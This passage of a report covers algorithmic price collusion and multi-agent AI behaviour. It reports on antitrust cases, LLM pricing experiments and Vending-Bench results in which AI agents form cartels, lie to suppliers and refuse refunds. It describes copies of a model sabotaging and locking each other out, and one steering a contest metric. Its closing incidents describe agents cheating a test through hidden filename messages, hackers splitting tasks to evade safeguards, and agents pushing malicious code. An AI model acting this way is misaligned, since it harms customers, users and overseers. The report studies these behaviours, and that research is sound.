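Under its 2025 settlement with the Department of Justice, RealPage may base up-to-date recommendations only on public data or the customer's own records. It may use other non-public data only if they are at least a year old and cover the whole country (Gardner and Londoño, 2026, *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*). A federal court later approved settlements of nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

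Several states maintain that the federal settlement doesn't end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia is also suing, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

In June 2026, drivers in California made similar accusations in a lawsuit against Marathon, Circle K and other fuel station operators, along with Kalibrate, the vendor that also had German customers. They allege that stations gave Kalibrate confidential data on costs and volumes. ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) describes a "restoration" feature that, according to the lawsuit, helps nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices together. Kalibrate told McGlinchy that it disagrees with the allegations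 and will defend itself.

If the allegations are true, a person designed the feature, and the case is more like a cartel than like the simulations. That would also add to the doubt about whether the German margins came from learning, though the lawsuit has no bearing on what stations did in Germany.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A court may infer an unspoken agreement from how firms behave, but not from high prices alone. A firm that watches its rivals and independently decides not to undercut them has not agreed to anything, even if all its competitors reason the same way and customers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

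One reason for this distinction is that a court would struggle to find a remedy. Judges are poorly placed to decide what price is reasonable, and they can't order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices. Clark and Ershov add that it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and that when people coordinate, their pricing rules exist only in their heads. Authorities have therefore concentrated on communication, which leaves evidence and which a court can forbid.

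| Practice | What keeps prices up | Usual position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent programs that learn | Each program's learned response to the others | Lawful without an agreement |
| Fixed repricing rules | Resets or faster reactions written by people | Lawful if each seller acts alone |
| A shared vendor | Common recommendations, possibly based on pooled data | Unlawful if competitors agreed, directly or through the vendor |

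Federal appeals courts have only recently begun to apply this distinction to software. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas casino hotels that used the same Cendyn pricing software. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case against hotels in Atlantic City. The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

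The lower court had found that the Atlantic City hotels knowingly used the same software, but not that they had agreed with one another. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that the hotels had adopted it over 14 years and that each kept the final say over its prices. The lower court also thought the guests had not sufficiently explained how Cendyn pooled confidential data. But the Third Circuit held that the guests' complaint plausibly described a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The ruling only allows the case to continue, because at this stage a court assumes the factual allegations are true.

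A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* attributes the different outcomes mainly to the allegation that the software pooled confidential data. The two courts disagree less than it appears, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim by the time of the appeal.

California went further in 2025 by amending its antitrust law to make clear that firms may be fixing prices if they use software that leads them to charge a common rate, even if they never communicate directly. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that the wording was too broad. The lawsuit against the fuel stations will be an early test of the law.

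### Stronger rules or existing ones

The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants courts to go beyond the existing approach. In *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, its senior counsel, Fisher (2026), argues that judges have made unspoken agreements too hard to prove because they assume that cartels are unstable. Fisher argues that pricing software can make cartels more durable and that courts should therefore demand less evidence of an agreement. Fisher revives an old argument by the judge Richard Posner that a price rise is an implicit offer, which competitors accept by matching it.

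Fisher also argues that although a court can't order firms not to react to one another, it can order them to stop sharing a pricing tool that keeps prices above the competitive level. This remedy would be workable in cases like RealPage's but would not help against two firms that each trained their own program. Yet Fisher cites programs that learn to collude as a reason for changing the law.

Gardner and Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, see no need for new legislation. They point out that existing law was enough to restrict RealPage, and that the Las Vegas case showed that using the same tool is not in itself collusion. Software can also help small firms that can't afford their own analysts. They consider competition the best protection, and would rather make it easier for new firms to enter markets, for example by relaxing zoning laws that limit housing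 construction.

They concede that settlements are an imperfect way to regulate, since they bind only the parties and set no precedent. They also mention the revival of the Atlantic City case, which shows how unsettled the law remains even for shared software.

Gardner and Londoño argue that studies of independent pricing programs find high prices only under special experimental conditions, such as few competitors and no new entrants. This is a fair criticism of the simulations, where collusion weakened when an extra seller came and went at random. But one of the studies they link to is the 2021 version of the German research, which used prices from real fuel stations. Having few competitors is also common for fuel stations, since drivers in many places have only two or three nearby.

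Clark and Ershov instead propose that authorities test independent programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Authorities could do this because a program's pricing rule can be examined, unlike a manager's intentions. Testing the response to a single price cut would not be enough, however, because most of the simulated sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited reacted the same way to a price rise.

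## Language-model agents that fix prices and fight over shared work

The pricing programs that economists trained from scratch began by choosing prices at random. A firm could instead use a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. With access to software tools, such a model can set prices, send emails or edit code. It starts with a great deal of relevant knowledge because its training text includes economics textbooks, business advice and news reports about cartels. In the experiments below, the network does not change during the game, so each agent adapts only through what it reads and the notes it keeps.

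Language models can use a strategy in the first round, without trial and error, if their training text describes it. This also makes it harder to call the strategy unscripted. Researchers who set up a market for language models may not mention price-fixing in the instructions, but the models' training text describes it many times.

### High prices within a few dozen periods

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning, but had agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set both sellers' prices for 300 periods. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit and was given a record of recent periods, along with short plans and insights it had written for itself. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination.

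*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. The Q-learning sellers had needed about 850,000 periods to settle, but they, unlike GPT-4, had started with no information about how competitors affect one another's profits.

Seemingly harmless details of wording in the instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written plans often included concerns about starting a price war, and Fish and colleagues identify these concerns as one mechanism behind the high prices. Lee is more cautious about such texts because other research has found that a model's stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its action.

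Language models can also collude by dividing markets between them, which an authority looking only for matching prices would miss. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms sold the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The agents could not exchange messages, but each withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply, leaving each firm with one market to itself.

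### With and without a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game in which the agents could sometimes talk to each other. Three to eight agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, sold goods that they all bought at a wholesale price of 10. Each aimed to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One pointed out that they all had the same costs, so a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and offered to divide the market into niches. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Their behavior is much easier to classify as collusion than the Q-learning sellers' because they put their agreement into words. If managers of competing firms had sent the same messages, a prosecutor could use them as direct evidence, with little need for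 economic analysis.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because competition can also produce identical prices. In the textbook form of this game, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, which drives every seller to the same price, at or just above cost. Distinguishing collusion from competition would require knowing how far above 10 the prices stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report.

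### Markets with different models

All the sellers in these experiments ran on the same model or closely related ones. Competing firms may well buy models from different AI companies, and it isn't obvious whether that would help or hinder collusion. Different models may predict one another less accurately, but a model that tends to charge high prices might also lead the others to raise theirs.

Lee tested this in the market from the Q-learning experiments, with four sellers instead of two. Each seller was one of four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, or a small DeepSeek model. These were each company's cheapest models, and Lee set them to do as little reasoning as possible. In every period, an agent saw the prices of the last 20 periods, its own sales and profits, and two notes of up to 40 words that it had written in the previous period.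 It never saw the demand formula and could not communicate. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 periods per run.

With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows the markets in which all four sellers ran on the same model. As before, a profit gain of 0 per cent means competitive profits, and 100 per cent means monopoly profits.

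| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

Across all the markets, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, both above the monopoly price. An agent has no history in the first period, so these prices can only come from the model and its instructions. Q-learning sellers had to discover high prices, but these sellers start with them. The question is therefore why their prices stop falling before they reach the competitive level.

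The high prices appear to last because no seller tries a serious cut, rather than because sellers retaliate, much as the audit of the Q-learning sellers concluded. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their prices after about half of all new undercuts. After that they almost stopped changing prices. Gemini sellers then responded to only 22 per cent of new undercuts with a cut of their own, and Claude sellers to 18 per cent. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 in that period, and would have a good chance of keeping the gain for a while. However, Lee did not force any price cuts and counted even a one-cent difference as an undercut, so the agents might respond more reliably to a large cut.

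Four of the 20 Gemini markets settled at their opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave. By the demand formula, about 93 per cent of customers buy nothing at that price, and each seller earns 0.034. If one seller alone cut its price to 2.00, it would earn about 0.49, 14 times as much. Even under permanent competition, each of the four sellers in a market would earn more than twice as much as at 3.00, so the threat of a price war cannot explain why they kept that price.

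The DeepSeek agents' notes were no more reliable. Half of their markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and half settled at prices between 1.6 and 2.2. In both cases the agents wrote that they had reached tacit collusion.

GPT's profit gain was negative because its agents set prices too high, not because they competed fiercely. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that the sellers lost most of their customers. In their plans, the agents never calculated profit and only aimed to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so the whole market followed whichever seller had changed its price last. A regulator that looked only at profits would mistake this for a competitive market, although customers were paying more than a monopolist would charge.

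Mixing the models had no consistent effect:

| Models in the market | Average profit gain in their single-model markets | Profit gain when mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 48% | 73% |
| Gemini and GPT | 29% | 35% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 52% | 33% |
| Claude and GPT | 32% | −4% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 4% | −11% |
| All four | 40% | 2% |

Lee attributes the pattern mainly to the price at which each market starts. Gemini opens at the highest price and stops cutting at the highest price, so its partners tend to settle higher than they would without it. In the market with all four models, three rivals pull the single Gemini seller's price down, and half the runs ended near the competitive price.

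These differences are uncertain because outcomes varied a great deal between runs. After a correction for testing seven mixed markets at once, only the drop in the market with all four models remains statistically significant, and on only one of the two tests Lee used. The finding about stability is much firmer. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it, and two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep a market from settling.

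When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini raised the price, but DeepSeek profited more without ever leading an increase. Gemini's sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Gemini, which rarely cut its price in response. Economists have described the same pattern among human firms, where a price leader loses sales to followers that price just below it. A court that looked for the most profitable seller would therefore miss the one that led the price increases.

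### A year of running vending machines

Lee's agents could only name a price. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives stronger models far more freedom. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent receives $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with customers.

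Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these agents at the same location, where customers almost always buy the cheapest option. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to TechFeed, the agents in the July 2026 round knew their competitors were AI agents but not which models, because each used a human name.

The first cartel to attract wide attention came in February 2026. Inc. reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was competing with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude Opus 4.5, and recruited all three to fix prices. They agreed to sell water for $3, according to Futurism, and Opus 4.6 also raised its rivals' costs by steering them towards expensive suppliers.

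Over the following months, Andon Labs tested new models as they came out. The rivals changed from round to round, so the rounds are not a controlled comparison.

| Round in 2026 | Main competitors | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 took part, but less often than earlier Claude models |
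| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had all fixed prices, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Andon Labs found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8. In one game, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened competitors with a price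 war if they went below the agreed price, the kind of explicit threat that economists had looked for in the pricing tables of Q-learning sellers.

Andon Labs was surprised by the poor earnings, not by the cartels. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted prices about twice as high from honest ones. Anthropic had written in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it worked as an agent. A co-founder of Andon Labs thought this explained the poor earnings, according to a post collected by Backlist. Lower robustness is consistent with the money lost to fraudulent suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the model had stopped deceiving others.

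### A return to cartels

The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in its five Arena games. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could control. In Andon Labs' other internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten.

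Part of the difference may come from how much the models communicate. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But even after Andon Labs adjusted for the number of emails, Fable 5 wrote about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

The most openly broken agreement came in July. According to TechCrunch, quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

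Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others. At $2.15, the margin on each bottle is 65 cents, so if the three sellers share customers equally, each makes about 22 cents for every bottle sold at that location. A seller at $2.14 earns 64 cents a bottle and gets nearly all the customers, so it makes almost three times as much until the others react. The two sellers in a single round of the pricing game faced the same choice, except that here GPT-5.6 Sol had first talked its rivals into raising the amount it could gain by undercutting them.

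Across the round, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway. It refunded customers $8.54 over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655.

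Opus 5 broke agreements and refused refunds but finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The Andon Labs leaderboard lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone, but TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both report that Opus 5 finished first with that amount.

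In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* found no collusion by any of the three new models, whereas earlier tests had found cartels. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. This suggests a real change from Opus 5, rather than just a lack of tempting offers from its different competitors.

All three models still lied to suppliers in the September round, although they would have passed a test for cartels alone. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5 once took about a fifth off each price it had paid and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had caught lying to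 suppliers.

### Whether a simulation excuses it

The agents often wrote that they were in a simulation. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reported this in February, and Andon Labs found the same in Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If no real customer pays the higher price, price-fixing may be no worse than bluffing in a board game, particularly for an agent told to do whatever it takes. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

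The game also did little to discourage misconduct. In July the agents could report one another to management, but every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing further happened. In one run, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund requests because it saw no clear penalty. An agent might have decided the same in a real business with equally careless managers, so the lack of penalties explains some of the conduct whether or not the agent thought the business was imaginary.

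Awareness of the simulation sometimes made Opus 4.8 more careful instead of worsening its behaviour, because it considered what punishment the designers might have programmed. It once declined to fix prices because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had turned down collusion on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term profit. A model that refuses only for fear of punishment may collude when it expects to go undetected.

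Fable 5's behavior is the hardest to explain as merely playing along with a simulation. It wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", rejecting that excuse, but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". Yet it would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, although simulated fraud harms nobody either. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, and warns against reading too much into one test. Alternatively, its training may have dealt with fraud more often or more directly than with price agreements.

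Awareness of the simulation alone also doesn't easily explain why the models differ. In the same kind of simulation and with the same goal, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude, and Opus 5.5 kept rejecting the idea. Knowing that the customers are imaginary probably makes some models more willing to collude, but their training also matters. Andon Labs mostly supports its account with quotations from the models' reasoning. It would help to know how often a model colluded when it had written about the simulation and when it had not.

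Telling agents not to collude may have little effect. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of language models chose how much of two products to sell. Prohibiting collusion in the models' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

### Three agents and one program

Vending machine operators share an interest in high prices, but Anthropic also tested agents whose tasks could not all succeed, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program running on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

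In every model that Anthropic tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when they could have concluded that someone had given out conflicting instructions by mistake. The agents began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. They cut off one another's access, wrote programs to keep disrupting the others, and disguised some of their actions. Each had only an ordinary software task, and nobody had told them to compete.

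Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four groups by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a solution. The fourth group contained conflicts that did not end within the four hours.

| Model | How episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of episodes unsettled |
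| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, mostly within two hours |

Truces usually began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents then removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked a human to decide. Some left written apologies. One copy of Opus 4.8 admitted that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

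The figure of 98 per cent overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic counts an episode as a truce even if one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. This happened in some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. More capable models could be quicker both to take forceful action and to end the conflict. Anthropic concludes that the ability to cooperate does not simply increase with other abilities.

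Not every truce returned the decision to a person. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest that the programming language with the fastest program would win. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopging". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, so two of the three users lost out in a contest they had never agreed to, under rules the winner had helped to choose.

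This experiment also bears on the question of simulations, because an agent can evidently consider drastic action while allowing that real people might suffer from it. One copy of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against the prospect of an endless conflict that would leave the shared program unusable.

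### Copies that make the same choice

In another Anthropic experiment, the agents shared a goal: groups of 10 to 80 had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. With 80 agents, those running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the program, but the changes often clashed and most never became part of it. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each one kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 got a high proportion of their changes accepted while also doing real work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

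Some clashes arose because agents running the same model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the program the same name. Lee's sellers likewise set identical opening prices. Such agents are also likely to make the same mistake at the same moment, so they are less able to correct each other than people who make different mistakes.

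This sameness can help or harm the agents, depending on the game. It helped the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game settle on a price. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could also talk, they all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

The most extreme result came from a computer system that could process only a limited number of jobs. When the agents had no way to coordinate, each tried to get its own jobs in first, and they soon set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This is another tragedy of the commons, like the shared orchard, but the orchard agents needed hundreds of games to learn to harvest well enough to ruin it, while the language-model agents already knew how to automate their requests.

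Anthropic suggests giving agents a common forum where they can agree on rules for using a shared system, though it says this would depend on the model and its instructions. A forum might well have saved the job queue, but when Anthropic gave its sellers a private channel, they used it to agree on minimum prices.

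## Why these outcomes are hard to predict and what testing finds

The researchers in these cases knew all the rules of their games, but they usually had to run the agents to find out what would happen. Theorists have found three reasons for this. A repeated game can have a vast number of equilibria, learning may never settle on any of them, and no general method can use the rules to predict where learning will lead in every game.

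### Too many equilibria

In the earlier example of two sellers, each earns 8 if both price high and 5 if both price low, while a seller that undercuts earns 10 and leaves its rival 2. A seller that always prices low earns at least 5, whatever its rival does. Game theorists call 5 the seller's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff its rival can hold it to.

If players meet indefinitely and are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

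Always pricing high is one such equilibrium. In another, both sellers price high in two rounds out of three, and in the third seller A prices low while seller B still prices high. A then averages 8.67 per round and B averages 6. B accepts the worse round because the alternative is permanent low prices and 5 per round. Longer patterns produce other averages for the two sellers. The rules and rewards are the same in every case, so a designer who studies only the rules and rewards can't tell which equilibrium the sellers will reach.

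The simplest proof of the folk theorem has the other players punish a deviator forever, even if this hurts them too. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain the same outcomes with threats they would have reason to carry out. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who punish. The theorem assumes that players know the payoffs and can see one another's past actions. It doesn't model learning, so it shows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

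The result can change entirely if both sellers know which round is the last. They will price low in that round, since there is no later round in which to punish them. They then have nothing to lose by pricing low in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round, so low prices are the only equilibrium. But Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that if each player thinks there is even a tiny chance that the other is following some odd rule, a long game with a known end can again have almost any of these outcomes, depending on the rule.

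### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if the players get there. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who gradually shift towards the moves that have worked best. If xᵢ is how often a player chooses move i, then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (average payoff of move i − average payoff of all the player's moves)

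Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how successful types spread through a population. It also describes a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which each update is tiny and the players never forget.

A win was worth 1 and a loss −1. The Nash equilibrium was to play each move a third of the time. When ties were worth nothing, the players' choices moved in regular patterns around this equilibrium but never approached it. The researchers then gave one player a small gain from every tie, at the other's expense. Of the five starting points they measured, three led to chaos when this gain was 0.25, and four did when it was 0.5.

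In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. In the most unstable case with a tie worth 0.25, they grew at a rate of about 0.049 per unit of time, or tenfold every 47 units. Measuring the players' starting habits a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend a forecast by only about 140 units. Chaotic and regular starting points also lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary one is.

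This evidence comes from computer simulations of a modified game, since ordinary rock-paper-scissors produced no chaos. It also depends on players having perfect memory. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2003) reports that when players gradually forget, the learning dynamics are qualitatively different and can include stable cycles as well as chaos. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports possible chaos even in games with only two moves per player, but leaves open whether more sophisticated learners would behave the same way.

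### Games with many players

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, used games with random payoffs to find out how common such behaviour is. Each player scores every action by what it would have earned against the others' current strategies. Old scores fade at a rate α, and β sets how strongly the player favours high-scoring actions.

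| | Players forget quickly | Players have long memories |
|---|---|---|
| **One player's gain tends to be another's loss** | One stable outcome | Cycles or chaos |
| **Players tend to gain together** | One stable outcome | Many stable outcomes, depending on the start |

More players make a single stable outcome less likely. When the players' payoffs are unrelated and each has a very large number of actions, the formula for a single stable outcome is

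α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players, e is about 2.718, and β is rescaled to allow for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten, so for a given β, ten players have to forget three times as fast as two.

The formula shows where a single outcome stops being stable, but not whether chaos replaces it. Sanders and colleagues used simulations to find that out, and these had to be small because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. With five players, they could simulate only four actions each. They also studied just one family of learning rules, though they mention later work by Pangallo and colleagues that tested six and whose results agreed with theirs. The finding that chaos is common therefore applies to large games with random payoffs and competing players who have long memories. A market or a game of hide-and-seek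 has much more structure than a table of random payoffs, and its agents learn from the results of their own actions instead of calculating what every action would have earned.

### Games built to produce any behaviour

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, first chose a pattern of behaviour and then asked whether some game would make learners follow it. Their players use the replicator equation, share one table of payoffs and start with the same strategy.

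Consider any system that has a finite number of variables, stays within a bounded region of a simple shape and changes smoothly over time. For any margin of error and any finite period, there is provably a payoff table that makes the players' learning track that system within that margin for that long. For example, an 11-by-11 table exactly reproduces the Lorenz system, a set of three equations famous for the "butterfly effect".

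The players in the Lorenz game still have no regret in the long run, which means that on average they do at least as well as they would have with the best fixed action. A guarantee of good average performance is therefore almost no help in predicting what a learner will do at any given time.

A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that learning in one such game can carry out the steps of any computer program. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Therefore, no procedure can determine for every game and starting point whether this kind of learning will ever come close to an equilibrium.

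The proof assumes that learning is continuous, but real programs learn in separate steps. For one common method that learns in steps, Andrade and colleagues showed only that it can imitate computations of limited size, and they left the full question open. Both papers also rely on games constructed for their proofs. The results rule out a prediction method that works for every game, but the designer of a particular market only needs one that works for that market.

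### Regular results from unpredictable paths

A chaotic path can still have a predictable average payoff. In the rock-paper-scissors study, every path gave the players the same average payoff as the Nash equilibrium, although their results varied more from moment to moment. But *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a model in which players learn in fixed-size steps and chaos also lowers their average payoff.

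The pricing experiments are also more regular on average than in individual sessions. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers settled at different prices in different sessions, but Schildknecht's repetition of the experiment produced much the same average profit gains. An economist could now forecast the average profit gain over a thousand new sessions quite confidently, but not the price in the next one. Even the forecast of the average would depend on results from earlier runs, because the experiment's rules alone wouldn't justify that confidence.

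Sanders and colleagues hope for a way to forecast outcomes that requires less computation. Engineers use the Reynolds number to estimate whether a fluid will flow smoothly or turbulently, without calculating the paths of individual eddies. The ratio of memory loss to strength of choice gives a similar estimate for random games. Nobody has yet shown that an equally simple number works for agents with neural networks.

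### Foreseeing the kind and foreseeing the instance

People can also foresee a kind of outcome without foreseeing the specific case. By 2018, Lehman and colleagues had collected enough stories of programs exploiting faulty simulators that anyone could have warned that hide-and-seek agents might do the same. But to predict box surfing, someone would have had to notice the particular fault that allowed it.

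In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (February 2025) divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete. They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, and warn that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

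In August 2026, Anderson reviewed three incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and wrote that "none of this was unanticipated". Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had published the 2025 warning, so the claim deserves some checking.

The first incident fits the warning best. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One of Hammond and colleagues' case studies covers essentially the same method of evading safeguards by combining several models that are each safe.

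In the second case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face and left one another messages in filenames. As Hammond and colleagues had warned, the group could do things that its members might not have managed alone, because agents used exploits that others had shared. But the goal was only to get the test answers, and individual agents seem to have had that goal from the start, since Anderson thinks that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for a way to cheat. None of the warnings that Anderson cites describes a message board made of filenames. OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it, and the agents later set up another.

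The third incident happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and pressured the maintainer of a free software project to accept malicious code.

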